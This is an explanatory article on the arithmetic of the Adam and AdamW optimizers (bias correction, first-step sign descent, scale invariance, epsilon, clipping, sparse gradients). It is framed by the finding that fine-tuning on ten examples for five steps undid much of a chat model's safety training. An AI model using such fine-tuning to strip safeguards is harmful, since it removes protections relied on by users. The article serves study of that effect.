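# Why Adam's updates ignore gradient size, and what that means for fine-tuning on a few examples

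## Fine-tuning on a few examples and how Adam works

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts an existing language model to a new task or style. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text has already set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the developer has often trained the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters using far less data, sometimes only a few examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ten examples and five parameter updates to undo much of the safety training of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta.

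It is odd that training on ten examples can change a model so much. The content of the examples presumably matters, and so does what the model learned in pretraining. The optimizer, the rule that converts each round of feedback into a change in the parameters, may matter too. For language models, the optimizer is usually Adam or a close variant, AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW as the standard choice for pretraining and the newer Muon as its challenger. *Optimizers and schedulers*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used training library, gives AdamW as the default for fine-tuning. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the same distance whether the feedback on it is strong or very weak, so even a few steps may shift a great many parameters.

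### From ten examples to five steps

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the response the trainer wants. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response, given the prompt, added up over the examples. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token adds its own term to the loss. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one to which it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss by making the wanted responses more probable.

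The optimizer uses the gradient to determine which way to change each parameter. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it is a list of about seven billion numbers, each positive if raising the corresponding parameter would raise the loss.

A batch is the group of examples used to compute one gradient, a step is one update of the parameters from one batch, and an epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With ten examples in a single batch, each epoch is one step, so five epochs take five steps. With batches of two, the same five epochs would take 25 steps. With the default settings in SBERT's *Training Arguments*, the documentation of a library for training text-embedding models, ten examples on one device would take six steps, from three epochs of two batches each.

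In ordinary training, a batch is a small sample of a large dataset, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. In the ten-example case, the batch is the whole dataset, so all five steps use the same examples. Leaving aside any randomness inside the network, the gradient changes between steps only because the parameters have changed.

The simplest optimizer is SGD, stochastic gradient descent. It moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss:

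θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α gₜ

Here θ is the parameter, g its gradient, α the learning rate (a number the trainer picks) and t the step number. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter with a gradient of 2 moves by 0.02, and one with a gradient of 0.002 moves by 0.00002. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky point out in their lecture slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, that the gradient tends to be large in directions where the parameters should travel only a short way, and small in directions where they should travel far. As a result, a learning rate low enough to keep training stable in the steep directions barely moves the parameters in the flat ones.

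### Adam, line by line

Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed *Adam*, which keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses their ratio to set the step. As an example, we can compute the second step for a parameter whose gradient is 0.004 on the first step and 0.002 on the second.

The first moment is a running average of the gradients:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

Kingma and Ba's default for β₁ is 0.9, so each step gives the new gradient a weight of one tenth and the old average a weight of nine tenths. The average starts at zero. With gradients of 0.004 and then 0.002, it is 0.0004 after the first step and 0.00056 after the second.

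The second moment does the same for the squares of the gradients:

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Squaring removes the sign, so this average reflects the size of past gradients but not their direction. With the default β₂ of 0.999, a squared gradient takes almost 700 steps to lose half its weight, compared with about seven steps for a gradient in the first moment. After two steps, v is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸.

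Both numbers are far too small. The plain mean of the two gradients is 0.003, more than five times the first moment, and the second moment is off by a factor of about 500. The cause is the start at zero, since after t steps the weights on the real gradients add up to only 1 − βᵗ and the initial zero holds the rest. Bias correction divides by exactly that shortfall:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

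At the second step the divisors are 0.19 and 0.001999, and the corrected values are 0.00295 and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, close to the plain means. Without the correction, both moments would be underestimated, the second more severely. Because the second moment is in the denominator of the update rule, the early steps would be much too large. Kingma and Ba observed that training without the correction often diverges when β₂ is close to 1.

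The last line makes the update:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The square root of the second moment is 0.00316, which is back on the scale of a gradient. Adam adds epsilon, 10⁻⁸ by default, to prevent division by zero, but it has no visible effect here. Dividing the first moment by this sum gives 0.93. With the learning rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, 5 × 10⁻⁵, the parameter moves by about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

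SGD at the same learning rate would have moved the parameter by 10⁻⁷, but this comparison is a little unfair because people who train with SGD choose much higher learning rates. Comparing two parameters in the same model is more informative. If a second parameter has gradients a thousand times smaller, SGD moves it a thousand times less, while Adam moves it by very nearly the same 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. This property of Adam is called scale invariance.

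The SBERT documentation still lists these defaults, 0.9 and 0.999 for the two decay rates and 10⁻⁸ for epsilon, but its learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the 0.001 that Kingma and Ba suggested. A β₂ chosen for long training runs behaves rather differently in a short one. At the fifth step, after bias correction, the second moment is almost exactly the plain average of the five squared gradients. The first moment also weights the gradients fairly evenly, with 24% on the newest and 16% on the oldest.

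AdamW differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, which discourages overfitting. Programmers used to implement it by adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which made the pull part of the gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that, after rescaling by the learning rate, this penalty is equivalent to a direct pull for plain SGD but not for Adam. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by the root of the second moment, so parameters with a history of large gradients decay less than they should. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and subtracts the decay from the parameter directly.

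The rest of the algorithm is the same, so the arithmetic above holds for AdamW too. The decay has almost no effect in a very short run. Hugging Face's sample configuration has a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. PyTorch, which it runs on, multiplies the two, so over five steps at the full learning rate the decay shrinks a parameter by about one part in a million. SBERT's default decay is zero, which makes AdamW identical to Adam.

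### Where the design came from

The idea of ignoring the gradient's size predates Adam by about two decades. *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning* (Riedmiller and Braun, 1993) introduced Rprop, which uses only the gradient's sign. Each parameter has its own step size, which grows by a factor of 1.2 while the sign stays the same and halves when the sign flips. Riedmiller and Braun objected that in ordinary gradient descent, gradients shrank with distance from the output, so the early layers of a network learned slowly. Rprop processes the whole dataset before each step, and Hinton and colleagues explained why it fails on small batches. A parameter with a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth should end up roughly where it began, but a sign-only rule moves it nine times one way and once the other. In their slides, they fix this with RMSprop, which divides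 the gradient by the root of a running average of squared gradients, so that the divisor barely changes between neighbouring batches. AdaGrad, introduced in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011), divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, to give rare but very predictive features larger steps. Adam combines RMSprop's decaying average of squares with an average of the gradients themselves, and adds the bias correction. A run with all ten examples in one batch uses the whole dataset for each step, which is the setting Rprop was designed for.

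### LoRA, and starting from zero

Adam's two averages require storing two extra numbers for every parameter being trained. This is one reason many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so a layer with input x computes W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

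A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) gives this as the reason for the choice. On the first step, only B changes, because A's gradient has B as a factor and is therefore zero. Adam's ratio for A is then zero divided by an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, which is zero. Without epsilon, it would be zero divided by zero.

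LoRA's matrices are new, so they have no gradient history. Full fine-tuning could reuse Adam's averages from pretraining, but it normally does not. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that developers who release a model's weights rarely release the optimizer's state. Hugging Face's training program also builds a new optimizer by default when a run begins, so both of Adam's averages start at zero.

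Over a long run, keeping the old optimizer state seems to make little difference. *Simple and Scalable Strategies* took a 405-million-parameter model already trained on 300 billion tokens and continued training it on 40 billion tokens of new text, with and without the old state. The two runs differed slightly early on but ended at similar losses. The paper attributes this to how quickly the old averages fade at the decay rates common in pretraining, 0.9 and 0.95. After five steps at those rates, however, the old first moment would still carry 59% of its original weight and the old second moment 77%, so the result is weak evidence about a run of only five steps.

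Warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually from near zero, can also keep the rate too low in short runs. Hugging Face's sample configuration warms up over 500 steps, so a five-step run would never get past 1% of the intended learning rate. To reach the full rate, such a run needs a shorter warm-up or none.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, did drop it, and their results suggest that the size of the early steps can matter a lot. They fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on recordings of Chinese dialects, using AdamW at a constant learning rate. For each model, they compared several rates and kept the other optimization settings fixed. At 10⁻⁵, one of the models, FireRed-LLM, improved smoothly from the start. At 10⁻⁴, with the same data and starting model, its error rate shot up at the beginning of training, on standard Mandarin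 as well as on the dialects, before the model recovered.

Those runs used 640 recordings per step, though, and a burst of transcription errors is different from a chat model starting to comply with harmful requests. When a model's behaviour changes after five steps on ten examples, how much of the change comes from the size of Adam's steps, and how much from the examples and the model?

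## What the algebra shows about gradient scale and the first step

For any model and any examples, Adam's update rule alone determines how far each parameter moves on the first step and tightly limits how far it moves on the next four.

### Why a constant factor cancels

Suppose a trainer multiplies the loss by a positive constant c and changes nothing else. Every gradient becomes c times as large. The first moment is a weighted sum of the gradients so far:

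mₜ = (1 − β₁)(gₜ + β₁gₜ₋₁ + … + β₁ᵗ⁻¹g₁)

It therefore grows by a factor of c as well. The second moment is the same kind of sum over squared gradients, so it grows by c² and its square root by c. The bias corrections depend only on the step number. If epsilon is zero, the constant disappears from the ratio:

c m̂ₜ / √(c² v̂ₜ) = m̂ₜ / √v̂ₜ

Kingma and Ba give this cancellation in one line, treating the gradients as given. In a real run, the second gradient depends on where the first step left the parameters, but the cancellation still holds. The first step is the same with or without c, so the second gradient is computed at the same point and again differs only by the factor c. The second step is then the same too, and so on to the end of the run.

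Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*, call an optimizer scale-free if multiplying any one parameter's gradients by a positive constant throughout training leaves the optimizer's path unchanged. Adam handles each parameter separately, so the constant can differ from one parameter to the next. SGD is not scale-free. Averaging the loss over ten examples instead of summing it makes SGD's steps ten times smaller but doesn't change Adam's.

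Scale-freeness partly solves the mismatch that Hinton and colleagues described between the size of a gradient and the distance its parameter should travel. Zhuang and colleagues prove that on a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss, a scale-free optimizer follows the same path however steep the bowl is along each parameter's axis. The proof requires the bowl to line up with the axes, so that changing one parameter does not change another's gradient. Parameters in a neural network do interact, so for networks the result is more of an intuition than a guarantee.

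### The first step

On the first step, each average contains one gradient, and bias correction removes the effect of the zero start completely. The corrected first moment is g₁ and the corrected second moment is g₁². Adam divides g₁ by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α sign(g₁)

This is sign descent: every parameter moves by exactly the learning rate, against the sign of its gradient. Here is the first step for three parameters at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with epsilon at its usual 10⁻⁸:

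| Gradient | First step with SGD | First step with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 × 10⁻⁴ | −5.000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | −5 × 10⁻⁸ | −5.000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −0.00001 | +5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | +4.995 × 10⁻⁵ |

The largest gradient is a million times the smallest, but Adam's three steps are equal to within a tenth of a percent. Epsilon causes the shortfall in the last row.

For a small step, each parameter lowers the loss by roughly the size of its gradient times the distance it moves. All three parameters move the same distance, but the first accounts for 99.99% of the improvement because its gradient is much larger. With LoRA, every entry of B that has a non-zero gradient moves by the full learning rate on the first step.

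The zero start of the second moment is essential to this result. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*, work out what happens if the second moment starts at some positive value v₀ instead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α g₁ / √(g₁² + v₀β₂/(1 − β₂))

With β₂ at 0.999, the formula multiplies v₀ by 999. If v₀ is 10⁻⁶ for all three parameters in the table, they move by 1, 0.03 and 0.0003 times the learning rate, so the step size again depends on the gradient's size.

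One of the paper's two proposals is to set each parameter's v₀ from its own gradients on a sample of the training data. This v₀ grows with the gradients, so a constant factor in them still cancels, but the proposal does change the size of the first step. By the formula, a parameter whose first gradient is typical of the sample moves by only about 3% of the learning rate, so the proposal works rather like a brief warm-up.

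Abduweili and Liu also measured the steps of a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as it learned to translate German into English. With standard Adam, many parameters moved by exactly the learning rate on the first step and by less afterwards. The overall first update was much larger than SGD's, even though SGD's learning rate was 100 times higher. Without warm-up, the training loss rose early in training. The loss may not rise in the same way during fine-tuning, because this network started from random weights. The size of the first step follows from the algebra, so it also applies to fine-tuning.

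Without bias correction, the first moment after one step is 0.1g₁ and the root of the second moment is √0.001 |g₁|, or about 0.0316|g₁|, so every parameter moves by 3.16 learning rates. If the gradient stays constant, the second uncorrected step is 4.25 learning rates and the fifth is 5.80, for a total of 23.6 over five steps, compared with 5 for standard Adam. With a β₂ of 0.95, the early uncorrected steps are too small instead, and the first is 0.45 learning rates. Some fine-tuning software has left the correction out, and researchers have tested the consequences.

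### After the first step

Later steps are also close to sign descent as long as the gradients have barely changed. *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Ma, Wu and E, 2020) proves this for Adam in the limit of very small, frequent steps, when each gradient is computed on the whole dataset. The result holds for any decay rates, because changing the weights in two averages of a nearly constant gradient barely changes their ratio.

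Their bound on the departure from sign descent, though, grows with the square root of the number of parameters and has the fourth power of the smallest initial gradient in its denominator. For a model with seven billion parameters, some of them with tiny gradients, the bound is far too loose to be useful. The reasoning still applies, to an extent that depends on how quickly the gradients change.

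Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, give a more informative account of the later steps. Leaving out epsilon, they rewrite Adam's ratio as a sign multiplied by a factor:

m̂ / √v̂ = sign(m̂) × 1 / √(1 + (v̂ − m̂²)/m̂²)

The second moment estimates the average squared gradient, and the square of the first moment estimates the squared average gradient, so their difference estimates the variance. The fraction inside the root therefore estimates the relative variance, which is the gradient's variance divided by its squared mean. If a parameter's gradient is the same in every batch, the factor is 1. If the noise is as large as the average gradient, the factor is 0.71, and if the noise is ten times as large, it is 0.10. The size of the average gradient affects the factor only relative to the noise.

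This is a sensible way to treat noise. When the noise equals the average gradient and follows a normal distribution, a single batch gives the right sign 84% of the time. Balles and Hennig calculate that the best factor for a sign of that reliability is 0.68, very close to Adam's 0.71. (Their calculation is for the sign of one batch's gradient, whereas Adam uses the sign of the running average.)

The interpretation assumes that gradients come from roughly the same distribution over the period the moving averages cover. Balles and Hennig say this is more realistic when noise is high and steps are small. In a run with all ten examples in one batch, the "variance" consists entirely of changes in the gradient as the parameters move. For example, if a parameter's gradient is 0.002 on the first step and −0.002 on the second, because the first step overshot, Adam's second step is only 5% of the learning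 rate, while plain sign descent would return the parameter to where it started.

This quantity is also not strictly a variance, because it can be negative. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* that the second moment is guaranteed to be at least the square of the first only if the two decay rates are equal. At the usual rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the second moment can be smaller than that, and a step can exceed the learning rate.

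*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) proves that, at every step and with bias correction included, Adam's update is at most √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)) times the learning rate, which is 10 times at the defaults. Kingma and Ba give a smaller bound of (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), or 3.16 learning rates at the defaults. They associate it with the most extreme case of a rare gradient, one that was zero on every step until the current one. Updates can exceed this smaller bound, since a gradient that keeps growing by 11% per step eventually produces steps of 7.27 learning rates. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) also notes that single updates can easily exceed the learning rate, and bounds their average size over a run instead.

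*Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound Adam's largest update to any parameter. Applying the inequality directly to Adam's two weighted sums gives the exact maximum, which over a long run is the 7.27 above. At the fifth step it is only 1.011, because both averages still weight the five gradients fairly evenly. So in a five-step run with the default decay rates and bias correction, no step can move a parameter by more than about 1.01 times the learning rate, apart from weight decay.

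### When the gradient shrinks

Scale invariance requires the same constant on every step. Gradients that shrink during the run do not meet this condition, and shrinking is what we would expect as the model fits its examples. Suppose a parameter's gradient falls tenfold over five steps, by the same proportion each time. With β₁ at 0.9, its steps are as follows, as multiples of the learning rate:

| Step | Gradient, relative to the first | Adam's step, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam's step, β₂ = 0.95 |
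|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

As the examples are fitted, the gradient has fallen by 90%. SGD's step would have fallen by 90% too, but Adam's has fallen by only 28% because the large early gradients are still in both of its averages. Adam's step shrinks at all because squaring gives those early gradients more weight in the second moment than in the first.

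The choice between 0.999 and 0.95 makes almost no difference here. Even with both decay rates at 0.9, the fifth step would be 0.78 learning rates. The choice of β₂ matters more in longer runs. Suppose the gradient keeps its original size for ten steps and then stays at a tenth of it. By step 100, the first moment has adjusted to the new size. With β₂ at 0.95, the second moment has mostly adjusted too, and the step is back up to 0.85 learning rates. With β₂ at 0.999, the second moment is still close to a plain average over all 100 steps, so the ten large gradients dominate it and the step is only 0.31 learning rates.

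Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, isolate this effect in a formula. They treat training as continuous in time and consider a stretch during which a parameter's gradient keeps its sign. Adam's ratio is then

sign(g) × (1 + (τ₂ − τ₁) d log|g|/dt) + remainder

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory times of the two averages, about 9.5 steps for a decay of 0.9 and 1,000 steps for 0.999. The derivative is the proportional rate at which the gradient's size is changing. The paper calls the middle term the magnitude lag. If the gradient falls tenfold over 10,000 steps, this term takes 23% off Adam's step at the default decay rates, and 0.2% if β₂ is 0.95. With equal decay rates it is zero.

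This is consistent with scale invariance, because multiplying a gradient by a constant does not alter its proportional rate of change, so the lag term stays the same. But this also rules out the stronger idea that Adam ignores gradient size altogether. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues say that even equal decay rates do not bring "complete invariance to gradient magnitudes", because the remainder still depends on the gradient's history.

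They also measured the size of each term in a network of 3,466 parameters, trained for 1,500 full-batch steps to classify handwritten digits. With both decay rates at 0.9, the sign term made up 98% of the update, counting each term by its absolute size. At the default decay rates, it made up only 42%, and the magnitude lag made up 45%. These figures cover parameters whose gradients had kept the same sign for 1,000 steps, so they describe a long run in a tiny network.

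Fernández-Hernández and colleagues show that with bias correction, the effective memory of each average starts at zero and grows towards its long-run value. By their formula, the two memories are 3.9 and 5.0 steps long after five steps, a gap of about one step, compared with about 990 in the long run. So most of the slowdown in the table above comes from how sharply the gradient falls, and little of it from the mismatch between the decay rates.

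### What Adam does not cancel

Adam adds a fixed epsilon to the denominator, so a parameter with a constant gradient g moves by |g|/(|g| + ε) times the learning rate at each step. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, that is 99.9% of the learning rate for a gradient of 10⁻⁵, half for a gradient of 10⁻⁸ and 1% for a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰. The update is therefore nearly independent of gradient size only when the gradient is much larger than epsilon.

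Zhuang and colleagues tested whether epsilon matters in practice by multiplying the loss by 10 and by 100 while training a 110-layer image classifier. AdamW's test error hardly changed at any learning rate or weight decay they tried, and the best settings stayed the same. But both changes made the gradients larger, which makes epsilon less important, so dividing the loss by 100 would have been a harder test.

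In the same experiment, Adam with an L2 penalty, the older way of adding weight decay, behaved very differently after each rescaling, and its best settings changed. This happened because the penalty adds λθ to the gradient, where λ is the decay strength, and scaling up the loss on the examples does not scale up this term.

On the first step, rescaling the loss can reverse the direction of Adam's update if there is an L2 penalty. For example, with a parameter of 0.02, a gradient of −0.0001 and λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.0002 to the gradient. The total is positive, so Adam lowers the parameter by a full learning rate, even though raising it would reduce the loss on the examples. If we multiply the loss by 10, the gradient becomes −0.001, the total is negative, and Adam raises the parameter by a full learning rate. AdamW raises the parameter by a full learning rate in both cases, minus a decay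 of 0.0002 times the learning rate. With epsilon at zero, AdamW is scale-free for any amount of weight decay, but Adam loses this property with any nonzero L2 penalty.

Adam also does not equalize the examples within a batch. The training program adds up the examples' gradients before Adam uses them, so an example with a large gradient counts for more. Suppose nine examples each contribute −0.1 to a parameter's gradient and the tenth contributes +1. The total is +0.1, so on the first step Adam moves the parameter by the full learning rate in the direction that reduces the tenth example's loss.

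Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, show how strong this kind of imbalance can be in forecasting models that train on many data series at once, such as sales figures and temperatures. If the loss is the squared error in each series' original units, a series with ten times the spread has 100 times the gradient for the same relative error. They trained a small Transformer on three artificial series whose spreads ranged from 1 to 10, and it learned the series with the largest spread about 50 times faster than the one with the smallest. That run used SGD, but the disparity persisted when they matched the overall size of the gradient, which suggests that an optimizer that normalizes that overall size would not remove it.

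Language models have a milder version of this imbalance. A token's direct effect on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token with a probability of 0.01 has 99 times the effect of one with a probability of 0.99. Low-probability tokens therefore have the most influence on the signs of the gradient, which determine the first step.

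### Warm-up, loss scaling and clipping

Warm-up changes the learning rate and not the gradient, so its effect on the update does not cancel. At 1% of the full rate, the three parameters in the first table still move by equal amounts, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ each, and in the same directions as at the full rate. The two averages accumulate gradients at the usual pace, because their formulas do not include the learning rate. The first full-sized step after a short warm-up therefore uses several gradients and need not be pure sign descent.

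Loss scaling is a trick for training with 16-bit numbers. The common FP16 format rounds anything smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, and on the first step Adam does not move a parameter whose gradient is zero. *Unit Scaling* (Blake, Orr and Luschi, 2023) describes the standard fix, which is to multiply the loss by a constant so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divide the gradients by the same constant in the optimizer. Some programs adjust the constant during training. Because the division happens before Adam updates its averages, neither a fixed nor a changing constant affects the steps, except for parameters whose gradients would otherwise have rounded to zero. If a program skipped the division, a fixed constant would still cancel, apart from changing how much epsilon matters, but a changing constant would not.

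Gradient clipping limits the size of gradients to keep training stable. The most common kind computes the norm of the whole gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if this exceeds a threshold, multiplies every entry by the factor that reduces the norm to the threshold. Ignoring epsilon, this doesn't change Adam's first update, because it doesn't change the sign of any entry. It doesn't change later updates either if the factor is the same on every step.

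The clipping factor usually varies from step to step, which can make Adam's later steps larger. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the gradient norm falls from 50 on the first step to 5 on the fifth, with every entry shrinking in proportion. Clipping divides the first gradient by 50 and the fifth by 5, so both reach Adam at the same size. If the program also clips the gradients in between, Adam's averages don't reflect the tenfold fall, and the fifth step is the full learning rate rather than 0.72 of it, as in the table above. Clipping would not make SGD's fifth step larger.

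Capping each entry of the gradient separately also leaves the first step unchanged, since a capped entry keeps its sign. Clipping each example's gradient before adding them up, as differentially private training does to limit the influence of any one person's data, can change the first step. With the nine examples and the tenth, halving the tenth example's contribution changes the total from +0.1 to −0.4, which reverses the step. Clipping Adam's update after the division also changes the step, by making it smaller.

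Even when clipping would otherwise cancel out of Adam's update, it can shrink the update by making the gradient small relative to epsilon. With epsilon at 10⁻⁸, a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves by 91% of the learning rate each step. If clipping divides that gradient by 50 on every step, it falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the parameter moves by only 17% of the learning rate.

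## What Adam does with tiny, noisy and rare gradients

A parameter's gradient can be small on average for three reasons. It may be tiny but have the same sign on every step. It may be pure noise, with positive and negative values that cancel out over time. Or it may be zero on nearly every step and substantial on a few. Adam treats these cases differently, and the size of the difference depends on how long the run has lasted.

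### Tiny but steady

A constant gradient much larger than epsilon moves its parameter by very nearly the learning rate on every step. Over a short run of five steps, a constant gradient of 1 therefore moves its parameter by about 5 times the learning rate, and a constant gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves its parameter only about 1% less, because of epsilon.

The gradient doesn't have to be constant for this to roughly hold. If it alternates between 1 and 3, the first moment is close to 2 and the second close to 5, so Adam moves the parameter by about 0.89 learning rates per step.

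### Pure noise

Now suppose a parameter's gradient at each step is an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These gradients are pure noise, so ideally the parameter would stay where it is.

The first moment weights the newest gradient by 1 − β₁, the one before by (1 − β₁)β₁, and so on. The variance of a weighted sum of independent draws is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which over a long run is

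(1 − β₁)² (1 + β₁² + β₁⁴ + …) = (1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁)

With β₁ at 0.9, the mean square of the first moment is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053, times σ². The second moment averages the squared gradients with weights that add up to one, so it stays near σ². The typical size of an update, measured by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared update), is therefore √0.053, or 0.23, times the learning rate. σ cancels, and β₂ does not appear in the result.

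*Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?* (Su, 2025) derives this figure to explain why models of different sizes, trained with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, almost always had root-mean-square updates between 0.2 and 0.3 times the learning rate after warm-up. A simulation with random numbers in place of gradients gave 0.225. Su's general formula allows for a non-zero mean gradient. It gives an update of 0.3 when the mean is about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so the gradients from single batches in these runs were mostly noise.

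The figure of 0.23 applies only once the first moment has averaged over many gradients. After t steps, bias correction multiplies the 0.053 by (1 + β₁ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ). On the first step this factor is 19, which makes the update one full learning rate. The first step uses only the gradient's sign, so the update is this large even if the gradient is pure noise. The typical update falls to 0.71 learning rates on the second step and 0.45 on the fifth.

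Noisy updates also cancel each other more slowly than independent updates would. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that momentum updates are correlated even when the gradients are not, because successive updates contain some of the same past gradients. With normally distributed noise and the default decay rates, a parameter is typically about 2.6 learning rates from its starting point after five steps, over half the distance a steady gradient would move it.

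The difference between noisy and steady gradients grows over longer runs. Each gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first moment when it arrives, 0.09 on the next step, 0.081 on the one after, and so on. These weights add up to one, so each noisy gradient eventually moves its parameter by about one learning rate in a random direction. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) calls this the diffusion rate and lists it separately from the size of each update, which is smaller. After 10,000 steps, these random movements typically leave the parameter about 100 learning rates from where it started, while a steady gradient moves its parameter by 10,000.

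Whether a gradient counts as noise depends on how the trainer forms the batches. In ordinary training, an accidental feature of a few examples affects one batch and is gone in the next. If all ten examples are in a single batch, the same feature affects every step, and Adam treats it as a steady gradient. A parameter whose gradient reflects only a quirk of those ten examples can then move by nearly the full learning rate on each of the five steps. The shortening of noisy updates that Balles and Hennig describe doesn't prevent this, because it responds only to variation between steps.

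### Zero until step t

Some parameters have a gradient of exactly zero on most steps. For example, a word's input vector has a gradient of zero on any batch that does not contain the word, unless the model shares its input and output vectors. *Product-based Neural Networks for User Response Prediction over Multi-field Categorical Data* (Qu et al., 2018) studies the same situation in models that predict clicks on adverts, where an input such as "London" may first appear long after training has begun.

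Suppose that a parameter's first non-zero gradient, g, arrives on step t. Both averages were zero until then, so the first moment is (1 − β₁)g and the second is (1 − β₂)g². Bias correction divides these by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, as on any other step. Leaving out epsilon, the size of the first move in learning rates is

(1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) × √((1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₂))

The size of g cancels again, but t does not. Bias correction divides by the total weight on all t steps, including the steps on which the gradient was zero. The table shows the result at the default decay rates, next to the update for steady and noisy gradients on the same step, all in learning rates:

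| Step | Steady gradient | Pure noise (root mean square) | First non-zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.23 | 3.16 |

The later the first move comes, the smaller it is, until step 12. After that it grows, because the second moment averages over many more steps than the first. The weight of a new gradient in the first moment falls to its long-run value of a tenth within a few dozen steps, while the weight of a new squared gradient in the second moment takes thousands of steps to fall to a thousandth. The first move exceeds one learning rate only from step 106. With β₂ at 0.95 it never does, falling to 0.43 of the learning rate at step 10 and levelling off at 0.45.

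The limit of 3.16 learning rates is Kingma and Ba's bound for sparse gradients. Steadily growing gradients could produce a step of up to 7.27 learning rates, but the blogger nor (2026), in *Remark #2*, considers such gradients too pathological to be likely in practice.

The same formula covers gradients that recur. Late in a long run, if a parameter gets the same gradient once every N steps, each arrival moves it by the amount in the table for step N. A gradient that arrives every 1,000 steps moves the parameter by 2.5 times the learning rate each time.

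### The moves that follow

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that Adam keeps updating a parameter between non-zero gradients, with no new information about it. On each of these steps, the first moment shrinks by a tenth while the square root of the second moment barely changes, so each move is about 90% of the one before. Late in a long run, the moves that follow a single gradient, including the first, add up to about 32 times the learning rate. If the gradient arrives on step 10 instead, the total is about 5 times the learning rate.

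Very short runs end before most of these moves can happen. Suppose a trainer makes one pass through ten examples in batches of two, which takes five steps, and only one example gives a certain parameter any gradient. The parameter moves by 3.0 learning rates in total if that example is in the first batch, and by 2.2, 1.6, 1.1 or 0.5 if it is in the second, third, fourth or fifth. The order of the examples can therefore change the distance the parameter moves by a factor of more than five. With SGD, the distance would be the same in any order if the gradient was the same.

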